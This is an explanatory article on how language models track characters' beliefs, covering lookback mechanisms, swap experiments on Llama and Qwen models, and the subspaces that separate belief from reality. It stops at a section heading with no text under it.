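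The researchers therefore wrote a dataset of simple template stories, *CausalToM*. In each story, two characters each fill an opaque container, so nobody can later see what is inside. In one, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers call a container's contents its *state*. Names, containers and contents come from lists of 103, 21 and 23 items, respectively, and the researchers can change each one independently.

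Under the prompt's rules, a character forms a belief only by performing an action or being able to observe it, and the model must answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container. The correct answer is therefore "coffee" when the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when it is what she believes the bottle contains. Some versions of the stories add sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob then also believes the cup contains coffee.

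Prakash and colleagues tested fifteen models. Only three answered more than 80% of questions correctly both with and without these visibility sentences: Llama-3-70B-Instruct (95% without them and 92% with them), Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Smaller models often failed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, got 95% without the visibility sentences but 72% with them. The researchers ran their interventions on the three successful models, using 80 pairs of stories in each experiment, all with questions that the model answered correctly.

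Characters in CausalToM never hold false beliefs. Each container is filled once, so a character either knows what is in it or has no belief about it. The model only has to tell knowledge from ignorance, while the story of the cup also requires it to track Carol's false belief.

### Pointers, addresses and payloads

A lookback works rather like a cloakroom ticket. The attendant tears a numbered ticket in two, pins one half to the coat and gives the other half to the guest. Later the matching numbers lead to the coat. Prakash and colleagues name the parts as follows:

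- The *source* is the original piece of reference information, such as an ordering ID (the number on the ticket).
- The *address* is a copy of the source at an earlier token, the one from which the model will later retrieve something (the half on the coat).
- The *payload* is the information that sits next to the address in that token's residual stream (the coat).
- The *pointer* is another copy of the source at a later token, where the model needs the payload (the guest's half).

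An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key, and if the query and key match, it copies the payload forward. The pointer and the address don't have to be identical vectors, since the head transforms both before comparing them.

The payload of one lookback can serve as the pointer for another. Llama-3-70B chains lookbacks this way when it answers a belief question, so the computation takes two lookbacks even when neither character can see the other.

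### One question through Llama-3-70B

When the prompt contains the story of Bob and Carla without visibility sentences, followed by the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the answer appears at the last token, the colon after "Answer". The computation runs from about layer 20 to layer 56 of Llama-3-70B's 80 layers.

The model first gives each character, container and state in the story an ordering ID. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second container and coffee is the second state. These IDs take effect at the tokens for the character and the container in layers 20 to 34.

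The model then gathers these ordering IDs in one place. By layers 33 to 38, the vector at "coffee" contains the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup, which form an address, and coffee's own ordering ID, which is the payload. The vector at "beer" has the same structure, with the IDs of Bob and the bottle as the address. Dai and colleagues' account did not include this step, which binds a character, a container and a state by putting their ordering IDs in one vector.

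When the question names Carla and the cup, the model copies their ordering IDs through those words to the last token. These IDs form the pointer "second character, second container", which matches the address at "coffee". The match retrieves only "second state", not the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call this step the *binding lookback*.

From layer 34 to layer 52, the last token holds the ID "second state" but not the word "coffee". In layers 52 to 56, the model performs the *answer lookback*: it uses this ID as a new pointer to find the token with the matching ID, then copies the word "coffee" from it.

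| Layers | Token | What its vector contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Carla" and "cup" in the story | Second character; second container |
| 33–38 | "coffee" | Address: second character, second container. Payload: second state |
| 34–52 | The last token | Pointer: second state |
| After 56 | The last token | The word "coffee" |

These ranges mark the layers where swapping a vector has the effect that the hypothesis predicts, so they overlap and their boundaries are approximate. The information may exist in earlier layers. According to an appendix of the paper, the characters' ordering IDs form at about layer 15.

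It isn't obvious why the model fetches an ID and then the word, when a single lookup could have returned "coffee". According to Prakash and colleagues, earlier work on entity tracking in texts without beliefs had already found a step like the answer lookback. This suggests that the model reuses a general-purpose routine to answer belief questions.

### Swapping the pointer

The strongest evidence for this account comes from a swap that makes the model give an answer that is wrong for both stories. In the original story above, the answer about Carla and the cup is "coffee". In the counterfactual story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with another new drink, so the answer to the same question is "tea". Prakash and colleagues copy the vector at the last token from the counterfactual run into the original run, varying the layer.

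Copying the vector after layer 56 makes the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector contains the word. Copying it anywhere between layers 34 and 52 makes the model consistently answer "beer". Tea is the first state in the counterfactual story and beer is the first state in the original, so at these layers the copied vector points to the first state.

The answer "beer", like "red" in the story of the cup, shows that the vector holds a reference to the drink and not the drink itself. The reference can't consist of the names "Carla" and "cup", because the model would then have searched for them in the original story and answered "coffee". A reference to a fixed token position would also give "beer", because the stories share a template. A similar swap between BigToM stories makes that explanation unlikely, because those stories don't share one.

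Swapping whole vectors could also transfer other information, so the researchers looked for a small subspace that produced the same change. They learned which of the main directions of variation to swap, and swapping only those also worked. Because they chose the directions by optimising for the predicted answer, the subspace shares the weakness of other learned subspaces. The whole-vector result is the main evidence because it involved no search.

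To test the binding lookback, they reversed the order of the story's two sentences without changing the words. They then replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" in the original story with the vectors at the same words in the reversed story, where beer came second. The two vectors for each word should differ only in their order information. The question still produces the pointer "second character, second container", but the matching address is now at "beer". The model's answer changes from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably when the vectors are replaced in layers 33 to 38.

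In another experiment, researchers swap the ordering IDs at their source, the words for the characters and containers. If they hold the vectors at the drinks fixed, the model switches its answer to the other drink. If they let the model recompute those vectors, it mostly keeps its original answer, because the pointer and the address both change and still match. Feng and Steinhardt also found that swapping the IDs on one side breaks the match and swapping them on both sides restores it.

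These tests do not show whether the model uses the character, because the container alone would be enough to find the right drink. To test this, the researchers asked about a container that the character had not filled, where the answer is "unknown". When they swapped only the characters' ordering IDs, the answer changed from "unknown" to a drink. The model therefore uses the character's ID as well as the container's.

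How the model arrives at "unknown" is less clear. Prakash and colleagues' algorithm covers only cases where some address matches the pointer. An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so a head with no good match still collects information from some tokens, and another part of the model must turn the lack of a match into "unknown". This step matters as much as the lookup for characters who should not know a fact.

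### When one character watches another

If a story doesn't say who can observe whom, a character knows only what that character did. If it says Bob can observe Carla, the model also has to treat what she did as something he knows. As with Carol and the colours, the sentence about what Bob can observe comes after "coffee", so the vector at that word can't record that he saw what she did.

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookback, the *visibility lookback*. At the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the model creates a *visibility ID* that represents the relation between the two characters. It keeps one copy of the ID at that sentence as an address, next to a payload, and places another copy at the question's tokens as a pointer. When the two match, the model brings the payload to the question, which adds Carla's knowledge to Bob's.

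The test starts with a story in which Bob cannot observe Carla, so the answer about Bob and the cup is "unknown". The researchers copy in vectors from a run in which he can observe her and check where this changes the answer from "unknown" to the drink.

| Vectors that the researchers replaced | Layers at which the answer changes |
|---|---|
| Only the visibility sentence | 10 to 23 |
| Only the question and answer tokens | After 31 |
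| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, replacing only the sentence or only the question does not work. This gap suggests that the model moves the information in two steps, first a pointer and then the payload. If it copied "Bob can see Carla" from the sentence to the question in one step, one of the two places should hold what is needed at nearly every layer. During the gap, replacing only the sentence leaves an outdated pointer at the question, and replacing only the question leaves an outdated address at the sentence.

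Replacing both adds less evidence, because it overwrites nearly everything the model has computed since the story ended, including what it has derived about who can see whom. It would probably succeed under many other mechanisms too.

The researchers conjecture that the payload is Carla's ordering ID, "second character". If so, the question about Bob would also carry that ID, which together with "second container" matches the address at "coffee". The model could then retrieve what Bob knows through the same steps it uses for Carla.

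To test this, they blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences and restored it one layer at a time. Accuracy fell, which they partly expected because the sentence has to collect the two characters' ordering IDs early on. But accuracy stayed low after layer 15 as well, so the sentence seems to gather more from the story than those IDs. This result fits the conjecture, but it also fits other explanations. With only two characters, a payload that meant "Bob also knows what the other character did", or even "Bob knows everything", would produce the same answers. A story in which Bob can see Carla but not a third character would distinguish these possibilities, but none of the three models reliably answers visibility questions about three characters.

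### How far the result reaches

The full set of swaps gave the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, so lookbacks are unlikely to be peculiar to one model. In those two, the researchers swapped only whole vectors, because searching for subspaces takes a lot of compute. All three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones may work differently.

Llama-3-70B answers more than nine in ten questions correctly, so using only those questions does little harm. But the resulting account describes how a model succeeds and doesn't explain the smaller models' errors, which could come from a failed lookback or from never using one.

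The design of the task is a more serious limit. The prompt defines when a character has a belief, so the model may be following a rule it has just read. And the link between Carla, the cup and coffee is a record of what she did, which the model could also use to answer "Who filled the cup?", a question that has nothing to do with her mind. The character who acts in these stories is also the one who knows, so the experiments can't show whether the model marks Carla as the one who filled the cup or as the one who believes it contains coffee.

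BigToM provides a partial check because it includes false beliefs. In Noor's story, oat milk is the first state and almond milk is the second, current one. Prakash and colleagues swapped the last-token vectors of two unrelated BigToM stories, one whose answer was the first state and one whose answer was the second. Swapping them between layers 33 and 51 changed the model's answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk", and swapping them after layer 59 changed it to the other story's answer, "thrilling plot". The pattern and the layers are close to those in CausalToM. The visibility experiment also gave similar results, with a gap between layers 17 and 26.

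But this pattern could also come from the shortcut that probes could exploit in BigToM, which is to pair "does not see" with the state that comes first in the story. The character does play some part, because the model answers "unknown" when the question names someone who isn't in the story, but gives one of the story's states if the researchers replace the vector at that name with one from a story that includes the person. As in the probing studies, each story has only one protagonist, so the results can't show that the model keeps two believers apart. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, partly because they could not repeat every experiment on BigToM.

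They also found that the subspace carrying the pointer in BigToM differs considerably from the one in CausalToM. The model seems to perform the same kind of lookup with different directions in its activations. This contrasts with Feng and Steinhardt's binding vectors, which often worked across tasks. The difference between datasets makes monitoring harder, because a researcher who finds the pointer's subspace in one kind of story can't assume it will be the same in another.

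Qwen2.5-14B uses the same two lookbacks when there are three characters, three containers and no visibility sentences. However, *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) finds that retrieval by order becomes unreliable for items in the middle of longer lists, and that models add other ways of finding them. Researchers are still working out where models store bindings. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a subspace for bindings that keeps its structure when researchers shuffle the text, and steering within it still changes the model's answers.

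### Which arrangement the lookbacks favour

The lookback results fit the view on demand better than they fit separate stores or a labelled record. Prakash and colleagues describe a model that keeps one entry for each drink, at the word for that drink, and uses the same lookups to answer questions about either character. It does not gather Carla's beliefs in one place and Bob's in another.

However, the evidence against separate stores is indirect. Without visibility sentences, only one person knows about each drink, so a record with one entry per drink looks the same as a store for each character. To tell the two apart, researchers need a belief that two characters share, as Carol and Dan do. Here a researcher could let Bob watch Carla, change the drink at the word "coffee" and see whether the answers about both characters change. The published visibility experiments replace the information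 about who can see whom and do not include this edit.

It is harder to tell whether the model stores a labelled record of each character's beliefs or works out a character's view on demand. The address at "coffee" includes Carla's ordering ID, which could be a label meaning that she believes the cup contains coffee. But Carla also filled the cup, so the ID could simply mark who filled it. Bob's case can partly settle the question. No label for Bob can be stored at "coffee", because the model has not yet read that he can observe Carla. The model could still have worked out at the visibility sentence that Bob believes the cup contains coffee, and stored a label there. The layer results count against this, because the visibility sentence seems to hold a relation between two people, and its effect on Bob's answer appears at the question, after layer 31.

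That timing may depend on the experiment. In CausalToM, the question comes right after the visibility sentences, so the model has nowhere else to combine them with the story. If the text went on to describe what Bob did next, the model might work out his belief at that point. The results show that the model can answer by working out a character's view when asked, but they don't rule out that it sometimes does so earlier.

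Steele and colleagues find that the model writes an asserted belief directly into a value slot, a small subspace that holds the value, and they treat the lookback as how a derived belief reaches that slot. They also find a router, a small subspace at the question that selects between belief and reality. Prakash and colleagues' pointer is also at the question. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion paper by the same team, describes the lookback and this selection as two stages of one mechanism. Steele and colleagues say the link still needs a direct test. They changed the vector at the question but did not examine how attention heads use it to find earlier tokens.

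## How a model keeps belief apart from reality

The lookback experiments show how a model finds the drink that Carla knows about. But nobody in those stories is mistaken, so the model never has to separate what a character believes from what is true. Steele and colleagues study cases where the two differ. When told that Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red, a capable model answers "blue" about Anna and "red" about the cup. It might tag each colour with its frame, marking "blue" as Anna's belief, or it might store both colours in the same way and select one when it reaches the question. Their experiments favour the second explanation, with some complications.

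### Stories that shortcuts do not solve

In the cup stories, the observer sees the first painter in some versions and the second in others, so a model can't consistently succeed by repeating the last colour or by using the BigToM shortcut of choosing whichever state came first. Steele and colleagues also compare a model's accuracy between the two orders. A large gap means the model is answering by position, even if its overall score is decent.

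Even with these controls, a model can find the painter Carol saw and copy that painter's colour. This doesn't require the model to have stored Carol's belief, but it is a good way to work out what she believes, and it is what computing her view on demand would involve.

Some small models rely on position. Of three models with about 3 billion weights, Qwen2.5-3B tended to choose the last colour mentioned, and Pythia-2.8b relied almost entirely on position. Pythia's accuracy halved when the painter whom the observer saw acted first. Falcon3-3B was unreliable in either order. At 7 billion weights, models from three families answered correctly whichever painter went first, as did much larger models such as GPT-4o. Qwen is the only family in which Steele and colleagues show the same design failing at about 3 billion weights and succeeding at 7 billion.

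This threshold depends partly on the prompt. With four worked examples before the question, a 3-billion-weight model was right on 87% of the stories about who saw which painter, regardless of order. On the harder task, where the text states both a belief and a conflicting reality, the examples raised a 7-billion-weight base model to 95%. They did not help the smaller model, which learned a strategy from them that depended on the order of the clauses. So the smaller model seems able to work out a belief from what someone saw, but not to keep track of a belief when the text also states a fact that contradicts it.

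*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) provides independent evidence that models respond to what a character missed. The study gave 41 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) a story in which an object moves. The models were more likely to name the original location when the character had a false belief, although the effect was considerably larger in humans. These results concern only the models' answers, so they can't show what happens inside the models.

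### Learning which directions to swap

Steele and colleagues use an automatic search called *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to find the subspaces they swap. In DAS, the researcher freezes the model's weights and trains only the map that selects which part of a vector to swap (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025).

In the simplest version, that map is a projection $P = QQ^{\top}$, where the $k$ columns of the matrix $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The number $k$ is the *rank* of the subspace, often 8 in these experiments.

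Training adjusts $Q$ to make the model's output match what the hypothesis predicts. Suppose Anna believes that the cup is blue in one text and green in another, and the hypothesis is that the chosen directions hold the colour. After the swap, the model should say "green". For many such pairs $i$, with edited vectors $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_i$ and predicted answers $c_i$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = -\sum_i \log p(c_i \mid \hat{\mathbf{h}}_i),$$

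which is small when the model gives the predicted answers a high probability. The researcher then tests the subspace on pairs that played no part in training.

A subspace that changes the answers it was trained to change is not very surprising. The more informative test is whether it also changes answers to a different kind of question. Steele and colleagues measure this by comparing it with two other success rates:

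$$T = \frac{f_{\text{cross}} - f_{\text{random}}}{f_{\text{own}} - f_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $f_{\text{own}}$ is how often the swap works on the questions used in training, $f_{\text{cross}}$ is how often it works on the other kind of question, and $f_{\text{random}}$ is how often it works with a random subspace of the same size. A score of 0 means the trained subspace transfers no better than a random one, and 1 means it controls both kinds of answer equally well.

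### Two routes to one value slot

DAS finds the value slot at the colour word the answer depends on. Steele and colleagues trained one subspace on asserted beliefs ("Anna believes the cup is blue") and another on derived beliefs, where the text says only what Anna saw. In Qwen2.5-14B, the subspace for asserted beliefs recovered 74% of its range on derived ones, and the subspace for derived beliefs recovered 79% on asserted ones. The two subspaces share about three directions.

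The overlap was less symmetric in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model trained further to follow users' requests. Its derived subspace still recovered 89% on asserted beliefs, but its asserted subspace recovered only 47% on derived ones. Steele and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes the model better at working out what someone saw, which adds something to the derived representation that asserted beliefs don't require. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, also instruction-tuned, did not show this imbalance, so the effect may be specific to Qwen.

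The two routes respond differently to information about who saw what. For derived beliefs, Steele and colleagues changed which painter the observer saw but left the painting unchanged. The model's answer switched to the other painter's colour in 99% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5% for Qwen2.5-14B and 99.5% for Mistral-7B, with 200 stories per model. They then added a sentence about who saw what to texts that state the belief outright. Both Qwen models kept the stated colour every time, and Mistral kept it in 95% of cases.

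This test shows that derived beliefs depend on what the character saw. Because it changes only the text, it does not show which part of the network computes those beliefs. Steele and colleagues assume that something like the visibility lookback does, but they have not traced this mechanism to particular attention heads.

In a real story, a stated belief can also become outdated. The researchers tested this on GPT-4o-mini with 80 stories that first state what colour Anna believes a cup is, then describe someone painting it another colour. If Anna saw this happen, the model gave the new colour 91% of the time. If she didn't, it gave the stated colour 84% of the time. When the text restated her old belief after she had seen the change, the model gave the old colour every time. So the model doesn't just repeat the last colour mentioned, and what Anna saw doesn't always override what the text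 says she believes. This evidence is purely behavioural, and the researchers have not repeated the test on a model whose activations they can edit.

The vector at the colour word can't contain a derived belief, because the sentence about who saw the painting comes later. The overlap in the shared slot may mean only that the model stores a colour in the same directions after "believes the cup is" and after "paints the cup". This is weaker than the claim that the model writes a finished belief into the slot, but it would still be a useful finding, because both routes would end by copying from the same kind of place.

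### The same slot holds what is true

The next experiments use texts that contain both a belief and a conflicting reality. Steele and colleagues trained a subspace to change the model's answer about Anna's belief, then used the same directions to change its answer about the real cup. The subspace kept between 87% and 95% of its range, depending on the model, which suggests that the slot is not specific to beliefs. A subspace trained on reality did much the same for beliefs, while random subspaces kept only about 3%.

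The result was stable in several other checks:

- In Qwen2.5-7B it held at five layers between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the network, with transfer from 0.80 to 0.97.
- In Qwen2.5-14B it held when materials replaced colours, with transfer of 0.94.
- Across five different samples of texts, transfer stayed between 0.89 and 0.96 in Qwen2.5-14B.

The result for Qwen2.5-7B is less certain because the model answered both the belief and the reality questions accurately enough to qualify on only one of the five samples, although transfer stayed between 0.81 and 0.92.

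The words "blue" and "red" have separate vectors, and the slot is the same few directions in each, so no single location in the text has to hold both colours. These directions hold the colour but don't determine whether the model reports it as Anna's belief or as the truth, so something else must.

### Routers at the question

Steele and colleagues look for the separation between belief and reality at the last token of the question. The text about Anna ends in "The cup is", which the model would complete with "red", although Anna believes the cup is blue. They run the model on a second text, the *anchor*, in which someone believes that a different object is green. They copy a small, trained subspace of the anchor's last vector into the last vector of the cup text. If the subspace carries a colour, the model should output "green". If it carries something like "report the belief", the model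 should output "blue", a colour that the anchor never mentions.

All three models answered "blue" in every case and never gave the anchor's colour. In the reverse test, an anchor stating a fact about reality changed the answer about Anna's belief to "red", also in every case. Each model was tested on 90 items. The trained subspaces therefore select which value the model reports but don't supply the value themselves.

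The belief router and the reality router are separate. Using one for the other's job recovered at most 28% of the effect in any run, below the 30% limit the researchers had set before testing models outside the Qwen family. The two routers' directions are also nearly at right angles. The table compares the routers with the slot, which does transfer.

| Model | Correct on belief and reality questions | Slot: transfer between frames | Routers: highest transfer between frames |
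|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% and 100% | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 96% and 97% | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 90% and 97% | 0.87 | 0.01 |

A swap can succeed even if the model doesn't normally use these directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping a subspace can change a model's output by activating a dormant pathway, one that has no effect without intervention. The model then behaves as if the researchers had changed the right feature. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) reports that Makelov and his co-authors recommend swapping in the residual stream to reduce this risk, which the router experiments do.

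Steele and colleagues also have more direct evidence. They ran two models normally, with no anchor, and deleted the router's directions from the last token's vector:

$$\mathbf{h}' = (I - QQ^{\top})\,\mathbf{h}.$$

In OLMo-2-7B, deleting the matching router cut correct answers about beliefs from 96% to zero and correct answers about reality from 100% to 2%. The model's answers shifted towards the colour from the other frame. Deleting the other router, or eight random directions, had little effect. Qwen2.5-7B showed similar drops (from 60% to zero for beliefs and from 77% to 2% for reality), but these are weaker evidence because the intact model already got many beliefs wrong. A dormant pathway would not explain these losses, since deleting directions that the model ignores should not change its answers.

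### Reality as the default

When the question mentions neither Anna nor reality, models usually report what is true. They completed "The cup is" with the real colour 75% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. This isn't a bias on its own, because most readers would take "The cup is" as a statement about the cup.

But models also fall back on reality when they should not. On false-belief questions with two colours to choose from, a 3-billion-weight model scored below chance because it tended to pick the true colour. The small Mistral model in the early steering experiments made the same kind of error when it attributed its own information to Noor. Because of this default, mistakes in simulating a character would leak facts the character should not know. If the model fails to select Carol's view, it is likely to have her call a cup red when she should think it is blue.

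It is less clear that the routers themselves are biased towards reality. In Qwen2.5-14B, the belief router could perform 16% of the reality router's function, while the reality router could perform only 1% of the belief router's. Steele and colleagues found no such difference in Mistral or OLMo-2, and the difference in Qwen2.5-7B was too small to be reliable over five repetitions. They regard the default as a general pattern in model behaviour, and the difference between routers as specific to Qwen.

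### A frame that a probe can read

One result seems to contradict the claim that the slot carries no frame. Steele and colleagues trained a linear probe on the colour words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to tell whether each word belonged to a belief or to reality. The probe was always right at every layer from 1 to 28. With shuffled labels, its accuracy fell to roughly chance.

Both findings can hold because the slot is only a small part of the vector. The slot's directions encode the colour, and other directions can encode the frame, so swapping the slot changes the colour and leaves the rest of the vector, including the frame, as it was. It is not surprising that the probe can read the frame at the colour word so early, since "believes" or "in reality" comes just before the colour, and attention can copy that information forward in the first layers.

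*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar gap in a different task, where models make recommendations that should follow from an internal belief. Researchers could still decode the belief in the upper layers, but steering it there no longer affected the recommendations.

The frame information at the colour word may still be useful. The router at the question has to lead the model to "blue" and not to "red", so the two words must differ in some way that makes this possible. The frame information could serve as an address, like the ordering IDs at "coffee" in the lookback account. Deleting it from the colour words and checking whether the routers still work would test this. If they stopped working, the model would have a labelled record for asserted beliefs, with the label next to the slot rather than in it, but it would still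 need something else for derived beliefs.

### Paintings, dreams and the past

A cup that is not green can be green in someone's belief, in a painting or in a dream, or it can have been green last week. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier called such contexts *mental spaces* and proposed that people handle them all with one operation. Formal semantics, the logical study of meaning, treats them separately because they follow different logical rules. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han ask whether a language model handles them with one operation or separately.

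The nine contexts are painting, belief, dream, movie, the past, yesterday, a hypothetical, a possibility and reported speech. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe at a later mention of the cup could read both its real colour (96% accuracy) and its colour in the other context (94%), with chance at 25%. But the link between object and colour was weak at that point. When the text described two objects, the wrong object's colours were almost as readable as the right one's, and the small difference faded within about sixteen sentences of filler. The model seems to go back to the source when it needs a colour, as in the lookback account, rather than carry every colour forward.

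The causal test covers five types of context. The researchers train a subspace to change which colour the model reports for a hypothetical, such as "if things were different, the flower would be white". They then apply it unchanged to a belief or to a sentence about yesterday. In Qwen2.5-3B, a swap within one type worked every time, a swap across types worked in 81% to 85% of cases, and a random subspace worked in 28% to 38%. Taking the middle of each range gives

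$$T \approx \frac{0.83 - 0.33}{1.00 - 0.33} \approx 0.75,$$

close to the reported average of 0.73. The averages for Falcon3-3B and Pythia-2.8b were 0.71 and 0.89. The researchers had decided beforehand to count 0.7 or more as evidence of a single mechanism, so two of the three models pass narrowly. A subspace trained on the past also worked for the future, which was not among the contexts used in training. Paintings were the weakest starting point in all three models.

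Belief had no special status. Hypotheticals and beliefs transferred to each other slightly better than the usual pair of unrelated contexts, although logicians distinguish them sharply. This fits Fauconnier's view better than the formal one, but the texts contain no cases where the logics of belief and hypotheticals would give different answers, such as a character who believes something about Clark Kent but not about Superman.

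The shared mechanism does not extend to the output. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* also measures how much each attention head directly raises the probability of a given colour word. In each of the three models, the eight heads that contribute most to the real colour and the eight that contribute most to the colour in the painting do not overlap. Both groups are in the late layers. A model can therefore keep two frames in a shared record and still use separate heads to output them, so separate heads are not evidence of separate stores.

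A model can also report one property of an object while reasoning with another. In one task, the text gives an object's colour and a rule that blue or green things go to Anna and red or brown things go to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, intervening on a subspace trained to control the reported colour changed that colour every time, but the model still assigned the object to the same person. A subspace trained on the recipient changed the recipient every time and the reported colour in only 32% of cases. The separation was less complete in Falcon3-3B, where the subspace for the reported colour also changed the recipient about half the time. If beliefs work this way, a model could correctly answer "What colour does Carol think the cup is?" and still use a different colour when it predicts which cup Carol reaches for.

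Larger models also combine contexts, such as past and belief in "Alice used to believe the cup was blue," when she may now believe it is red. In Qwen2.5-14B, the value slot transferred between the past and present beliefs at 0.90, while the routers did not transfer at all. The routers were also separate in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B. The models did poorly on one combination, tending to ignore what Alice *might* believe when also given what she does believe.

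### Whether the subspaces are the model's own

A search for a mechanism can find one that the model lacks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves an extreme version of this problem. If researchers may use arbitrarily complex maps between a network's activations and the steps of a proposed algorithm, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm, so a match is no evidence that the network uses that algorithm. The subspaces here are linear and small, which greatly reduces the risk of finding a mechanism that isn't there. The random subspaces and the deletion test reduce it further, though neither is a proof.

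In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) studied rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". In three models they trained a subspace that looked like a router, since it switched the answer between "dog" and "cat" every time on new items. When they applied it to the same kind of rule with "fox" and "owl", it worked at most 1.3% of the time. In one model it did carry over to Tamil and Chinese versions of the rule that kept the words "dog" and "cat". The subspace was tied to those two words and did not select between answers in general. They note that without the test on new words, they would have wrongly certified it as a router in all three models.

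The belief router passes a related test. If its subspace had been tied to particular words, it would have pushed the model towards the anchor's colour, and that never happened. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced". But the answers in these experiments are always one of four colours. Steele and colleagues replaced colours with materials when they tested the slot. The equivalent test for the router would be to train it on colours and apply it to materials, or to a character's beliefs about where something is.

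As a control, the researchers copied a belief router into questions that already asked about a belief, which should change nothing. In Qwen, this partly disrupted the answers. In Mistral, the control was uninformative because copying the router preserved 67% of answers, while copying a random subspace preserved 63%. The researchers attribute the failure in Qwen to anchor texts that push the model into a slightly unnatural state. The router's effect may therefore be less precise than its perfect scores suggest.

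Another weakness of the evidence on other contexts is that the tests use models of about 3 billion weights, the size at which models fail to keep a belief apart from a conflicting reality. Of the three models, Pythia-2.8b has the highest transfer between contexts, yet it answered at chance in a separate test of how many contexts a model can keep apart. Intervening on a subspace can evidently push Pythia towards the right colour even when the model doesn't reliably choose it unaided. The tests on larger models are more convincing but cover fewer contexts.

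Both papers are preprints from July 2026 by the same three researchers, who wrote the texts, set the thresholds and ran the controls. The belief experiments use models of 7 and 14 billion weights and short template sentences about painted objects. Larger models answer the same questions without error, but the researchers examined only those models' answers. They have located the slot and the routers only to within a broad band of layers, and have not identified the attention heads that connect them.

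### One character's router against another's

The routers separate a character's belief from reality, but a model that tracks several characters also has to separate their beliefs from one another. Suppose Carol believes the cup is blue, Dan believes it is green, and it is really red. A router that means "report what someone believes" would rule out red but leave both blue and green as possible answers.

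The existing experiments don't show whether the routers do more than pick out the alternative to reality. Most of the texts contain one real value and one alternative, so "the alternative" is enough to identify the right colour. That may also be why a subspace trained on hypotheticals works for beliefs. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* suggests that models select all contexts other than reality in a similar way, and that the sharp separation is between these contexts and the default. It leaves open whether two non-default contexts have separate routers. The separate routers for past and present belief don't settle this, since both beliefs are Alice's and the present one may act as the default.

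A researcher could test this by applying the anchor method to a text about Carol and Dan. They would copy the router's directions from a question about Carol in another text, where she holds a belief about a different object, into the question "What colour does Dan think the cup is?"

- If the answer changes from "green" to "blue", the directions carry whose belief to report.
- If it stays "green", they carry at most that the question is about a belief, and the model identifies Dan in some other way.

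The second outcome would fit the lookback results, where the character's ordering ID helps to find the right drink. The question would then contain two separate pieces of information, one for the frame and one for the person. Results on objects give this some support. When a text describes a cup and a bowl, each with one colour in reality and another in a painting, the model's representation is close to the sum of a part for the object and a part for the context. But nobody has shown that the same holds for characters, who differ from objects because they are the source of the frame.

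The nearest experiment on separate agents, *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026), used small transformers trained from scratch rather than a pretrained language model. The transformers learned to predict sequences produced by two simple interacting programs. Each program has a hidden state, and its output becomes the other's input, so a transformer has to estimate both hidden states to predict the sequence well. Linear probes could read the two estimates almost perfectly, and the estimates were in separate subspaces. When the researchers replaced the estimate for one program with one from a different sequence, the transformer's predictions changed almost exactly as they should, closing about 98% of the gap to the expected predictions. This did not work for every pair of programs tested.

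Keeping the estimates separate also takes fewer dimensions. If the first program has $R$ possible hidden states, and the second has $S$ possible hidden states and $X$ possible outputs, one joint estimate needs up to $RSX - 1$ dimensions, whereas separate estimates need only $R + SX - 2$. When $R$, $S$ and $X$ are all 3, the joint estimate needs up to 26 dimensions and the separate estimates need 10. The saving grows quickly with more agents.

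These results show that a transformer can learn separate stores when the training data favor them. But Ehrlich and colleagues use "belief" to mean the transformer's estimate of each program's hidden state. The programs themselves have no true or false beliefs about a shared world. The saving also depends on the estimates starting out independent of each other. In a story, what Carol and Dan believe usually comes from the same events, so storing the events once and selecting a character's view when needed could be more efficient.

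## Where tracking fails: many characters, nested beliefs and reworded stories

The experiments that identified the lookbacks, the value slot and the routers used stories with two or three people and a few objects. A novel or a group chat has more people, who come and go and have beliefs about one another's beliefs. A model can go wrong in such a text in at least three ways, and identifying each requires different evidence.

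| Failure | In the story of the cup | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Nothing in the activations links Carol to the blue paint any more | Probes and interventions find no link (though they can miss one that takes an unexpected form) |
| Selection | The link exists, but the model retrieves Ben's colour | A probe still reads "blue", or an edit or hint at the question brings it back |
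| Use | The model answers that Carol thinks the cup is blue, but predicts that she will reach for a red one | The model gets one question right and the other wrong about the same story |

### Twenty names in one text

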